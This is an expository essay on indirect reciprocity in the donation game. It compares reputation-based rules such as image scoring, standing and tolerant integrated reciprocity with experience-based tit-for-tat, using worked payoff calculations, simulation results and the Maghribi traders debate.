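Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, asked what a community can achieve if records contain only a person's own past actions, as when a merchant asks an agent's former employers how the agent behaved but not how the employers behaved. In their model, two people who meet see only each other's records. Both help if both records are good, and otherwise both refuse. A record becomes permanently bad after a certain number of refusals, and a small share of helpful acts are mistakenly recorded as refusals.

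Whether this works depends on two numbers, measured in units of what each person gains from mutual cooperation: g, the saving from refusing somebody who helps, and l, the saving from refusing somebody who refuses. A refusal does the same damage to Ana's record whoever her partner is. If she is to prefer helping people with good records *and* refusing people with bad ones, refusal must therefore save her more in the second case, so l must be larger than g. Clark and colleagues prove that, when lives are long and errors rare, strategies of this kind can sustain cooperation only if

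g < l / (1 + l).

The donation game fails this test because with b = 3 and c = 1, the saving from refusing a helper (g) and the saving from refusing a refuser (l) are both 1/2. If g stays at 1/2, l has to exceed 1, so refusing a refuser must save more than twice as much as refusing a helper. Some real situations are like this. For example, driving off a predator is dangerous for an animal, but much more dangerous if the others stay behind.

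This result is compatible with the proof that generous scoring, which also looks only at a person's own actions, sustains cooperation in the donation game. Generous scoring leaves people indifferent between helping and not helping, whereas Clark and colleagues accept only equilibria in which people strictly prefer to do what they are supposed to do. That is a reasonable requirement for a norm that must last for generations in a trading community.

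Even when the test is met, plain records exclude many people from cooperation. The number of refusals allowed must be high enough for honest people to survive errors in their records, but low enough that people with spotless records cannot refuse freely for years. As a result, the share of people who cooperate cannot exceed l/(1 + l) when lives are long and errors rare. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the limit is 71%, and the other 29% have bad records they can never repair.

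Slightly richer records remove this limit. In a companion paper, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), the same three economists let a person's record depend on what both people did in a meeting, and found that communities can then sustain a much wider range of behaviour. Hübner and colleagues also used the other person's action in their remedy for games beyond the donation game.

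Records also have to stay with the people they describe. On an online market, a seller with bad ratings can often come back under a new name, so no punishment can leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer. Wolitzky describes a remedy that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in 2001, in which newcomers owe dues, for example by cooperating with established members who sometimes refuse to cooperate in return. The dues make starting over less attractive, but they also burden honest newcomers.

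### News that arrives at once, late or never

Letters and rumours take time, but so far we have considered only news that is unavailable or there when people need it. In 1990 the sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie compared three situations: partners are isolated from everyone else, others learn about their dealings at once, or others learn about them after a delay. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) gives a version of the model for the first two situations, and a fixed delay requires only one change to its calculation.

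Suppose each member of a community of n people meets one other member at random in each period, so the chance of meeting any given person is π = 1/(n − 1). People recognise each other. They help a partner until they learn that the partner has refused somebody, and then refuse that partner for ever. Someone who always helps earns b − c in every period, or (b − c)/(1 − β) in total. An unconditional defector earns b from each partner who has not yet learned of a refusal, and nothing from the rest.

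**Isolated partners.** Only people who have met the defector know about the refusals. After t periods, the next partner is still unaware with probability (1 − π)ᵗ. Adding up the defector's expected income over all periods gives b/[1 − β(1 − π)], and helping is better if

β > c / [c + π(b − c)].

**News at once.** Everyone knows from the second period on, so the defector earns b a single time, just as against one tit-for-tat partner. The condition is therefore the same:

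β > c/b.

**News after D periods.** Until the news arrives, the defector earns as much as in the isolated case, and afterwards nothing. Only the first D terms of the sum remain, so helping is better if

(b − c)/(1 − β) > b × [1 − (β(1 − π))ᴰ] / [1 − β(1 − π)].

With D = 1 this is the condition for news at once, and as D grows it approaches the condition for isolated partners. In a very large community, where π is close to zero, it simplifies to

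βᴰ > c/b.

The left-hand side is the chance that the defector is still in business when the news arrives.

With fifty people, b = 3 and c = 1, the conditions give these minimum values:

| When others learn of a refusal | Minimum discount factor β | Further meetings needed with anyone |
|---|---|---|
| By the next period | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| After 2 periods | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| After 5 periods | 0.79 | 3.8 |
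| After 10 periods | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| After 20 periods | 0.93 | 13 |
| Never | 0.96 | 24.5 |

Instant news helps a great deal, but even news that takes ten periods to arrive cuts the number of further meetings needed by more than two thirds. Contagion requires about four meetings, roughly the same as news that takes five periods. The advantage of news grows with the size of the community, because isolated partners need more and more meetings, while news that takes ten periods never requires more than about 8.6, provided it still reaches everyone.

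The model favours reputation by assuming that nobody makes mistakes. Corten and colleagues point out that an accidental refusal to cooperate harms only one relationship when partners are isolated, but in a well-informed community it can turn everyone against the person who made it. Like image scoring, the strategy also has the flaw of treating a refusal to cooperate with a known cheat as a new offence. In a laboratory experiment with groups of six, Corten and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between the isolated and informed conditions.

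### Who passes on the news

In these calculations all news is equally useful, whoever it comes from. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) simulates a prisoner's dilemma on a network of 240 players, each with about 24 neighbours, in which players sometimes copy their most successful neighbour. It compares two ways of using information about a partner. "Connected" players copy what the partner last did to a mutual acquaintance, so the three form a closed triad. "Unconnected" players copy what the partner last did to any of the partner's acquaintances, including people the player will never meet.

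Connected players did better in most runs, even when unconnected players outnumbered them at the start. In a closed triad, a player who cheats one member soon faces consequences from another, and all three have to keep dealing with each other. But unconnected players reached full cooperation in one set of runs where they made up half of the initial population and there were no connected players. They could also take over in a regular network of small cliques, where most information comes from nearby anyway.

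Tit-for-tat, however, beat both. Connected players overtook it only when Righi and Takács made players forget some of their partners' past actions. Larger populations alone did not favour reputation. The simulation does not test whether reputation takes over where people seldom meet, because every player met every neighbour in every period. It shows that reputation can make up for poor memory among people who meet constantly.

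Some real-world evidence comes from Peru, where Dean Karlan and colleagues asked residents of two shantytown communities in Lima whom they spent time with and whom they had borrowed money from. In their model, summarised by Wolitzky, a lender can trust a borrower he hardly knows if a chain of friends connects them, because a borrower who defaults loses those friendships. The value of the weakest friendship in the chain limits how much can be borrowed through it. The survey results were consistent with the model, and indirect links mattered about as much for borrowing as direct ones. Here reputation extends trust beyond the people one knows well, but it depends on direct relationships at every step.

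Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) note in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* that closed triads also let people check gossip against what a mutual acquaintance knows. People whose contacts do not know each other hear from more independent sources but have fewer ways to hold any of them to account.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of reputation standing in for long acquaintance is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Mediterranean. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, still list them among the prominent examples of cooperation in a community. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to Sicily, where an agent sold them and sent back the proceeds. The merchant could not watch the sale, so he could not tell whether an agent who reported a low price had been unlucky or had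 pocketed the difference.

The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 and 1993 that the merchants solved this problem as a group. They hired agents from within their own circle, and their business letters carried news of prices, shipments and misconduct. If an agent cheated one merchant, all of them refused to hire him until he had paid compensation. Greif's evidence came from letters in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo where the community kept worn-out papers. Around 1055, merchants accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement. On Greif's reading, traders as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him and resumed them only after a settlement.

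Greif's model also explains why a merchant in Sicily would join a boycott of an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent stays honest if his future earnings are worth more than what he could steal. An agent with a clean record could lose work with many merchants by cheating, but a known cheat expects no other offers, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Merchants therefore have a selfish reason to avoid him, even if they care nothing about the victim. People could also cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputations, much as under the standing rule. The arrangement thus avoids the problem that undermines both contagion and image scoring, where people who are supposed to punish would do better not to.

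Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the documents in 2012 and rejected this account. In their view, none of Greif's cases demonstrates a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively. They found merchants who went to court, and merchants who did business outside the supposed coalition. When merchants put pressure on an agent without going to court, they thought it involved mainly the two parties and their immediate associates. Edwards and Ogilvie did not deny that a good name was valuable, but they thought the Maghribi traders combined reputation with law, as European merchants did.

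Greif replied in the same year that the court cases they cited were unrepresentative and often did not involve agents in long-distance trade. He accused them of misreading several of the sources that did involve such agents. He also used a quantitative survey of the documents to argue that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and agents.

The letters show that merchants wrote to each other about agents' conduct, that agents worried about what others heard, and that some merchants broke off relations over offences against somebody else. This is enough to show that indirect reciprocity operated. The letters are much weaker evidence that *everyone* refused to hire a cheat, because the surviving papers are a haphazard selection, and a merchant who quietly kept employing him would have had little reason to write about it.

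The number of boycotts and lawsuits does not settle which mechanism kept agents honest either. If the threat of a boycott worked well, few agents would have cheated and few boycotts would have taken place. Lawsuits may likewise be rare because the courts were weak, or because the prospect of a lawsuit was enough to deter cheating. Many merchants also employed the same agents for years, so an agent who cheated would have lost a valuable relationship even if no letter reporting it had reached Sicily.

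## The case that personal experience wins when partners meet again

A merchant who has employed the same agent for years can judge him from other merchants' letters or from his own records of their dealings. Most models of indirect reciprocity leave out this direct experience. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of the field, these models suit a large population whose members cannot choose whom they meet, are unlikely to meet again, and share reliable information about everyone's past. Villages and workplaces are rarely like that. Gilbert Roberts (2008) made this objection in *Evolution of direct and indirect reciprocity*. If people do meet again, they can choose between helping those who helped others and helping those who helped them, and a theory of reputation has to explain why they would choose the former.

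### Image scoring against experience scoring

Roberts simulated small populations in which direct and indirect reciprocity competed. Image scorers judged a partner by how it had treated anyone, while experience scorers considered only how it had treated them. Other players used standing, under which refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm a player's own standing. All strategies started equally common, and natural selection then changed their shares. Roberts compared populations whose members rarely met the same partner twice with populations whose members had few partners and met them many times.

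Image scorers lost to experience scorers as partners became more likely to meet again. Suppose Ana's image score has fallen because she refused to help Ben, who never helps. If Carla is an image scorer, she may now refuse Ana, although Ana would have helped her. If Carla is an experience scorer, she remembers that Ana helped her last time and ignores what happened with Ben. An experience scorer knows nothing about her partner at their first meeting. This disadvantage matters less the more often they meet, whereas more meetings do not correct an image scorer's misjudgment of Ana.

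Standing did better, and could compete with experience scoring even when players met the same few partners many times. Roberts concluded that indirect reciprocity can compete with direct reciprocity only if reputation predicts a partner's behaviour as reliably as experience does.

Reputation can be unreliable in two ways. Carla may hear false gossip about Ana, or she may have all the facts right and still draw the wrong conclusion, because an image score treats every refusal alike.

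### Small groups

Roberts started the simulations with every strategy equally common, which limits what they can establish. Such a population already contains plenty of reciprocators, and whether cooperation survives often depends on how many there are at the start. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, therefore tried a thousand random starting mixtures for each setting. Phelps also points out that some earlier simulations could not be used to answer the question. In 2008, for instance, Giangiacomo Bravo and Lucia Tamburino found that image scoring led to cooperation both when partners were likely to meet again and when they almost never did, but their players could not switch from one source of information to the other.

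In Phelps's model, a group of three, six or ten players has a limited number of interactions, usually between 5 and 50 for the whole group. In each interaction, a random player may help another, who gains ten times what the helper gives up (3.5 times in a second version). Players use one of four strategies: always help, never help, image scoring or tit-for-tat. Phelps ran 100,000 simulations for each mix of strategies in the group to estimate the payoffs, then calculated how the strategies would spread in a larger population if those with above-average payoffs became more common.

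The payoffs for three players and 100 interactions show what each source of information is useful for. If everyone always helps, each player earns 0.9.

| Group | Tit-for-tat earns | Image scorer earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players and a defector | 0.45 | – | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Two image scorers and a defector | – | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A defector gets half as much from two image scorers as from two tit-for-tat players, because each image scorer also learns from the defector's dealings with the other. But the image scorers earn only a third as much as the tit-for-tat players. About half of an image scorer's chances to help involve the defector, so its acts of help and refusals roughly cancel and its score stays close to zero, the minimum for receiving help. Once both scorers have fallen below zero, neither ever helps again. Two tit-for-tat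 players keep helping each other whatever they do to the defector. They earn 0.45, exactly half of 0.9, because half of their dealings are with each other.

Tit-for-tat does not take over in small groups. In groups of three, the surviving mixtures lean slightly towards it. In groups of six and ten, with all four strategies present, it generally ends up rarer than image scoring but more common than unconditional help. It becomes more common relative to image scoring as the number of interactions per player rises. Both kinds of reciprocity persist throughout, including in the version with the lower benefit and the one where players tend to copy common strategies.

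This supports the case for experience only in part. One reason not to read too much into it either way is that players in groups of six and ten had few meetings with each partner to learn from. Ten players form 45 pairs, so 50 interactions amount to about one per pair, compared with a little over three in a group of six. The number of meetings per pair depends on both group size and the number of interactions, and it is low in most of these settings. When Phelps allowed ten players only 13 interactions, tit-for-tat was practically indistinguishable from always helping, because hardly anyone met a former partner.

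Tit-for-tat players and image scorers also behave identically once the defectors have gone. They all help each other and earn 0.9, so neither has an advantage. This accounts for some of the coexistence that Phelps found. Which strategy matters more depends on how they perform while defectors are still around, especially whether they can start from a poor position and still drive defectors out.

### Which kind of reciprocity evolves

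Schmid and colleagues tested this in simulations where players can change their strategies. There are 50 players, and a player who receives help gains five times what the helper gives up. At each step, one random player either tries a new strategy drawn at random (a mutation) or looks at another player and may copy that player's strategy. Copying is more likely if the other player earns more. In the first set of simulations, onlookers make no mistakes, and mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Schmid and colleagues ran the process through 20 million new strategies, once with players who could use only their own experience (λ = 0) and once with players who took all of a partner's dealings into account (λ = 1).

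In both cases the population spent nearly all its time in one of two states. Players either almost never helped or were conditional cooperators, who always help those who have just helped and often refuse those who have not. Populations spent the following shares of time in conditional cooperation.

| | Experience only | All dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Few games (δ = 1/2) | 14.7% | 63.5% |
| Infinitely many games (δ = 1) | 94.3% | 75.3% |

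More games help both kinds of reciprocity, but they help reciprocity based on personal experience far more. At δ = 1/2, two players who have just met can expect one further meeting. Generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium at this δ, since it only requires δ to be at least c/b = 0.2, but populations that rely on experience still defect about 85% of the time.

At the other end, personal experience wins even though onlookers see everything correctly. Judging people by their reputation therefore holds cooperation back for some reason other than false information.

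Schmid and colleagues then tested each state separately by counting how many new strategies appeared before one displaced the existing population. With infinitely many games, conditional cooperators lasted about equally long under both kinds of reciprocity, but defectors were easier to displace when players relied on personal experience. The two kinds therefore differ mainly in how easily cooperation starts.

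### How cooperators damage each other's names

Suppose a share z of a large population are conditional cooperators and the rest never help. A cooperator judges each person by that person's last action towards anyone, always thinking well of them if they helped and forgiving a refusal with probability q. Nobody makes mistakes. How often does one cooperator think well of another?

Call that probability g, and consider Ana, who is a cooperator. With probability z her last partner was another cooperator, whom she helped with probability g. With probability 1 − z it was a defector, whom she helped only if she had forgiven an earlier refusal, which has probability q. The chance that her last action was to help is therefore

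h = zg + (1 − z)q.

Carla thinks well of Ana if Ana helped, and also if Ana refused and Carla forgives her:

g = h + (1 − h)q.

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for g gives

g = [q + q(1 − q)(1 − z)] / [1 − (1 − q)z].

This expression appears in Schmid and colleagues' payoff formula. With q = 0.2, g is 0.37 when a tenth of the population are cooperators, 0.47 when half are, and 0.77 when nine tenths are. It reaches 1 only when no defectors are left. Each time Ana refuses a defector, she loses some of the other cooperators' help, and the cooperators who refuse her then look worse to everyone who sees it.

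The average payoffs per game follow from this. Two cooperators help each other with probability g, and a cooperator helps a defector with probability q, so under reputation

- a cooperator earns gz(b − c) − q(1 − z)c;
- a defector earns qbz.

Under experience, cooperators never fall out with each other, because what Ana does to Ben is no concern of Carla's. However, a defector receives help at every first meeting as well as after each forgiven refusal. Averaged over all meetings with the same partner, a cooperator helps a defector with probability s = 1 − δ + δq, and so

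- a cooperator earns z(b − c) − s(1 − z)c;
- a defector earns sbz.

Both payoffs under experience rise in a straight line as cooperators become more common. Under reputation, the cooperators' payoff curves upwards, because each additional cooperator brings more help and also makes the existing cooperators think better of each other. For b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.2, the formulas give these payoffs, with the cooperator's before the slash and the defector's after it:

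| Share of cooperators | g under reputation | Reputation | Experience, δ = 1/2 | Experience, δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | −0.03 / 0.10 | −0.14 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.50 | 1.70 / 1.50 | 1.90 / 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 2.76 / 0.90 | 3.54 / 2.70 | 3.58 / 0.90 |

The reputation column does not depend on δ, because in a very large population each player plays a great many games in total, even if any given pair seldom meets. This is an idealization, but not an extreme one, since with fifty players and δ = 1/2, each can expect 49 further games.

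When partners seldom meet, experience lets defectors earn too much. At δ = 1/2 they earn three times as much as they do under reputation. Cooperators also earn more under experience in every row except the first, but which strategy spreads depends on which earns more. When partners meet very often, reputation loses its advantage because the single free gift at the first meeting no longer affects defectors' payoffs, which are then the same in both columns. Cooperators still damage each other's good names under reputation, which doesn't happen under experience.

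Setting the two payoffs equal shows how common cooperators must be before they do better than defectors. The result is a little algebra on Schmid and colleagues' formulas, not something they report:

- under reputation, z > c / [b(1 − q)];
- under experience with δ close to 1, z > qc / [(b − c)(1 − q)].

In the example, these shares are 25% for reputation and about 6% for experience. Forgiving less makes the gap wider. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the share drops to a little over 1% for experience but only to 21% for reputation. The share for reputation cannot fall below c/b, which is 20% here, however strict people are. A new strategy starts with a single player and at first has to spread by luck, so it is much more likely to reach 1% or 6% than 21% or 25%. This explains why defectors were easier to displace under experience in the simulations.

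At δ = 1/2 the order reverses, with experience needing 37.5% cooperators and reputation 25%. Cooperation based on reputation is also easier to defend. A conditional cooperator can resist defectors only if its forgiveness, q, is below the level that makes people indifferent. For fifty players at δ = 1/2, that level is 0.6 under experience and about 0.8 under reputation. New strategies have a random level of forgiveness, so more of them will be strict enough under reputation. As δ approaches 1, both levels approach 0.8, which fits the finding that established cooperators then last equally long.

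Phelps's three-player groups showed the same two effects. The two image scorers held the defector to lower earnings than two tit-for-tat players could, but in doing so they stopped cooperating with each other.

### Why frequent mutation hurts reputation more

The simulations so far assume that new strategies appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. This assumption favors reputation, which works best when almost everyone is a conditional cooperator. In real communities, people join, leave, experiment and misunderstand the local rules. To allow for this, Schmid and colleagues varied the mutation rate from one mutation in ten thousand updates to one in every update.

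More frequent mutation had little effect on cooperation through experience, but cooperation through reputation fell quickly once about one new strategy appeared per generation, which is one mutation in every fifty updates in a population of fifty. Under reputation, cooperators became easier to displace and defectors harder. The number of different strategies present at any one time hardly differed between the two kinds of reciprocity, so cooperation through reputation was less robust to the same variety of players.

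The formula for g gives an idea of the size of the effect. Rearranged, it says that one cooperator refuses another with probability

1 − g = (1 − q)²(1 − z) / [1 − (1 − q)z].

With q = 0.2, cooperators who rely on reputation refuse each other about 6% of the time when 2% of the population are defectors, 13% when 5% are, and 23% when 10% are. Cooperators who rely on personal experience never refuse each other in any of these cases. Random new strategies are not all outright defectors, so the actual damage will differ, but reputation will still lead cooperators to refuse each other more, because players who refuse often enough that others should refuse them also damage the reputations of those who do.

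More forgiveness would limit the damage. At q = 0.5, the same 5% of defectors make cooperators refuse each other only about 2% of the time. But then defectors get help half of the time, and the share of cooperators needed for reputation to get started rises from 25% to 40%. Players who rely on experience do not face this trade-off as long as they make no mistakes about their own partners, because they can be as strict as they like with defectors without refusing each other.

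### Why reputation does best in the middle

In those simulations, everyone had to use the same source of information. Schmid and colleagues also let players choose, so that a new strategy could come with either λ = 0 or λ = 1. All players started as defectors. Three of the settings, each averaged over a thousand runs, turned out like this when mutations were rare:

| Re-meeting probability δ | Further meetings per pair | Observation error ε | What evolved |
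|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Mostly defection |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.001 | Cooperation, mainly through reputation |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.01 | Cooperation, mainly through experience |

The number of meetings and the error rate both change from row to row, so the three settings cannot separate their effects. Schmid and colleagues varied each across a range of values and again found that reputation was most common at intermediate numbers of meetings. With fewer meetings, players did not learn to cooperate through either reputation or experience. With many more, they could establish cooperation through experience, which needs fewer cooperators at the start and is unaffected by onlookers' mistakes. The pattern was similar when players could also adopt values of λ between 0 and 1.

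The first row shows that players may rarely reach cooperation even when it is provably an equilibrium. With b/c = 5 and fifty players, generous tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 0.2, while generous scoring with a 10% error rate has a minimum δ below 0.01. Both are therefore equilibria at δ = 0.3, and by the usual conditions cooperation should be easy, but players who started from defection hardly ever reached it.

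The second row shows that experience does not always win when partners meet again. At δ = 0.9, two people meet ten times on average, yet players still mainly used reputation. The break-even shares above do not predict this, since with q = 0.2 they favour experience once δ exceeds about 0.63. They describe only how easily conditional cooperators can gain on defectors when all the cooperators use the same source, and leave out competition between the two kinds of cooperator. Reputation is also about as accurate as it could be at an error rate of one in a thousand. The simulations therefore support a narrower claim, that experience wins when partners meet very often, and with fewer meetings if onlookers make mistakes or new strategies keep arriving. With a mutation in one update out of fifty, players relied on reputation in a much smaller range of settings, and cooperation within that range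 was lower too.

### How much depends on the rule for judging people

The arguments so far all concern first-order rules, such as image scoring and generous scoring, which judge what a person did and ignore whom they did it to. The case against reputation so far applies largely to these rules, because the harm starts when Carla thinks less of Ana for refusing to help Ben.

Under standing, a player who refuses to help someone in bad standing keeps her own good standing. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review, notes that other theorists had found standing better than image scoring at establishing cooperation in a population with a more complex structure, and that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's comparison also favored standing in most cases. In Roberts's simulations, standing can also withstand competition from strategies based on personal experience, which image scoring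 can't.

The payoff formulas make it possible to see roughly why. Suppose that everybody agrees on who is in good standing and nobody makes mistakes. Ana can then refuse Ben without losing her standing, so cooperators always think well of each other, and g is 1 however many defectors there are. Replacing g by 1 in the formulas for reputation gives

- z(b − c) − q(1 − z)c for a cooperator;
- qbz for a defector.

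These are the same payoffs as under experience when δ is close to 1. Cooperators again need only about 6% of the population to do better than defectors, instead of 25%. With standing, people who never meet twice can do as well as tit-for-tat players who meet forever. Whenever δ is below 1 they do better, because a defector no longer gets help from each new partner. I think this is why Roberts found that standing remained competitive with few partners and many meetings, because people then get almost the same treatment under both rules.

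This depends mostly on the assumption that everybody agrees. When opinions are private, people who disagree about Ben will also disagree about whether Ana was right to refuse him, and cooperators again lose each other's help for refusing defectors. Roberts's condition is therefore harder for standing to meet than it sounds. Carla needs accurate news of what Ana did and the same opinion of Ben that Ana had when she refused him, while an experience scorer needs neither.

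Another solution keeps the scoring rule but changes how people meet. In most of these models, Ana's partner is chosen at random, and if she gets Ben, she must either help a defector or have a refusal on her record. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let players donate to anyone in their group, or to no one, so Ana could pass over Ben and help Carla. Image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection with random pairing, but almost maximal cooperation with partner choice. A merchant picking an agent, or a buyer picking a seller, is closer to partner choice than to random pairing, so the weakness of image scoring may matter less in markets than the random-pairing models suggest.

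Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) raise the more general difficulty that direct reciprocity can be enough to sustain cooperation in small groups, while in large groups information about others is often too noisy for reputation to work. If so, people can agree on each other's standing mainly in places where they know each other well enough to do without reputation. The argument has less force where there is a public record, as in an online market, because large numbers of strangers can see the same history. Without such a record, the argument depends on how quickly information gets worse as a group grows. The simulations can't settle this because their error rate was chosen by hand.

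## The case for using experience and reputation together

People meeting for the first time have no experience of each other, but they may know each other's reputations. What they later learn for themselves is often more accurate. The simplest way to combine the two is to rely on reputation at the first meeting and on experience afterwards. Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin proposed a rule of this kind, Observer Tit-for-Tat, in 1992. A player using it refuses to help at the first meeting if the partner's last act towards a third party was a refusal, and otherwise helps. From the second meeting on, the player uses ordinary tit-for-tat. Sigmund connects the rule with Alexander's idea that people watch others to find partners for exchanges of their own.

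### What Observer Tit-for-Tat gains and loses

Suppose Ben never helps and has just refused Dan. Ana then meets Ben three times, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Ana's rule | Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Helps | Refuses | Refuses | −1 | 3 |
| Observer Tit-for-Tat, if she knows about Dan | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Knowing about Dan saves Ana 1 only once, because under tit-for-tat she would refuse Ben from the second meeting anyway. Ben loses more, since he misses a benefit of 3 from every new partner who has heard about him. The partners in the calculation that opened the case for reputation treat a defector in exactly this way.

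The rule does worse with a partner like Carla, a tit-for-tat player who last refused Ben. Ana sees only a refusal, so she refuses Carla at their first meeting while Carla helps. At the second meeting each copies what the other did, so Ana helps and Carla refuses, and they keep alternating. At δ = 0.5, Ana earns 3.33 on average from the relationship instead of 4, and Carla earns 0.67. If both used Observer Tit-for-Tat and both had just refused a defector, they would refuse each other at every meeting.

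A little algebra shows when the gain outweighs the loss. Take one Observer player among many tit-for-tat players and a few defectors. She saves c at a first meeting with a known defector, and loses (δb − c)/(1 − δ²) by starting a quarrel with a cooperator. Tit-for-tat players refuse defectors at every meeting except the first, so the chance that a cooperator's last act was a refusal is δ times the share of defectors. Gain and loss are both proportional to that share and to the chance that she has heard the news, so neither affects the comparison. Observer Tit-for-Tat beats plain tit-for-tat if

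c > δ(δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for δ below about 0.64, or just under three meetings per pair. With more meetings, the quarrels reduce payoffs by more than the warnings raise them, even though everything Ana heard was true.

Two changes make the rule safer. If Ana judges by standing, refusing a known defector doesn't count against Carla. If Ana and Carla both forgive a third of refusals, a quarrel started by one of them lasts three refusals on average, provided they keep meeting.

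### Choosing whom to deal with

Observer Tit-for-Tat assumes that partners are already assigned, but people also use reputations to choose their partners. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, distinguish this reputation-based partner choice from indirect reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, an observer gives something up to reward the original helper. With partner choice, the observer may simply want a good partner, and the helper benefits because earlier generosity makes them more likely to be chosen.

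In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, if Ana has to deal with whoever turns up, knowing that Ben is a defector saves her 1, however often they will meet. If she instead has room for one lasting partner and can choose between Ben and a tit-for-tat player, choosing correctly is worth c + (b − c)/(1 − δ) to her, which is 5 at δ = 0.5 and 21 at δ = 0.9. When she can choose her partner, reputation becomes more valuable as the number of meetings grows, so it does not replace repeated meetings.

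Ana also has more reason to help in public. Helping costs her 1, and she gains overall if it raises her chance of finding a lasting partner by more than c(1 − δ)/(b − c), which is 25 percentage points at δ = 0.5 but only 5 at δ = 0.9. Nobody has to reward her out of duty. This avoids a problem with image scoring, where people have to refuse to help defectors even though refusing damages their own reputations.

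These figures are for a case in which Ana cannot leave. If she can drop Ben after one bad meeting and quickly find somebody else, she loses little beyond that meeting by choosing him. Reputation is therefore most useful for choosing partners who are hard to replace, such as an agent who already has the merchant's goods.

Roberts tested partner choice without lasting relationships. In the simulations described earlier, letting players choose whom to help raised cooperation from 52% with random pairing to 96%. Cooperation reached about the same level when every player started as a defector. Standing produced 85% cooperation without choice and 96% with it, so the extra information that standing requires added nothing once players could choose. In groups of four, which offer little choice, image scoring with choice reached only 71%. When choosiness could evolve, about half of the players were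 choosy and cooperation averaged 88%.

Cooperation also stayed at 96% when each player had only about one turn as a donor and one as a recipient, so partner choice can work among people who never meet again. The simulations do not test whether it works even better as the start of a long relationship, which is what the calculation above adds.

### Refusing only when both sources agree

People who know someone well still hear what others think of that person, which may conflict with their own experience. In 2025 Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki proposed a rule for combining the two, called tolerant integrated reciprocity. *Reputation or personal experience?*, the team's own short account, describes a player who knows how a partner has treated them and what reputation the partner has from dealings with others. The player refuses to cooperate only if both are bad.

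| | Partner has a good name | Partner has a bad name |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner has helped you** | Help | Help |
| **Partner has refused you** | Help | Refuse |

The top and bottom rows do not apply at a first meeting. If Ana and everyone else help new partners by default, Ben gets help once from each of them, as under tit-for-tat. If Ana instead relies only on his reputation, she follows Observer Tit-for-Tat.

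The team simulated populations of individual players under a wide range of social norms, which are rules for assigning good and bad reputations. Players sometimes did the opposite of what they intended or assigned the wrong reputation. Tolerant players sustained cooperation under more norms than players who relied on reputation alone, and the difference was clearest when errors were frequent. The tolerant rule was especially robust when combined with the standing norm, and cooperation then stayed high even with substantial errors of both kinds.

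A simplified calculation, which is not one of the team's results, helps to explain the effect of errors. Suppose that each source reflects only the partner's last relevant act, and that any act turns into its opposite by accident with probability e. Let r be the share of acts that are refusals. A tolerant player intends to refuse only if the partner's last act towards the player and last act towards somebody else were both refusals. If these are independent, the chance of that is r², and in the long run

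r = e(1 − r²) + (1 − e)r².

With only one source, as in tit-for-tat or strict image scoring, r replaces r² on the right-hand side, and the only solution is r = 1/2. The table shows the share of decisions in which people help. It also includes a strict rule under which people refuse to help after a single bad signal.

| Acts that go wrong | One source only | Refuse only if both are bad | Refuse if either is bad |
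|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 20% | 50% | 77% | 23% |

When people use only experience or only reputation, each accidental refusal leads to another refusal, until someone cooperates by accident. Under the tolerant rule, an accident spreads only if it coincides with a second one. The strict rule also uses both sources but does far worse than either alone, so how people combine the sources matters more than whether they use both.

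The comparison slightly understates how well experience alone can work, because people who use only experience can also forgive. If they forgive a third of refusals, they help about 88% of the time when 5% of acts go wrong. That is much better than 50% but still below the tolerant rule's 95%.

The calculation also depends on errors in experience and reputation being independent. If Ben's parcel to Ana gets lost and her complaint damages his reputation, one accident has made both sources wrong. The team's model partly avoids this problem by basing reputation on a person's dealings with other people. In a small community, the two sources will often reflect the same incident, and the tolerant rule then protects people less.

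### Why standing suits the tolerant rule

A tolerant player treats people with a bad name in two ways, helping some and refusing others. Norms differ in what they make of this:

| Norm | After helping someone with a bad name | After refusing someone with a bad name |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Standing | Good | No loss of standing |

Image scoring penalizes the tolerant player for refusing Ben, and stern judging penalizes her for helping someone who has a bad name but has always treated her well. Standing allows both, so a player who follows the tolerant rule without mistakes keeps her good standing as long as people agree on who has a bad name. This is probably why the combination did so well, although we can't predict the size of the effect from the rules alone.

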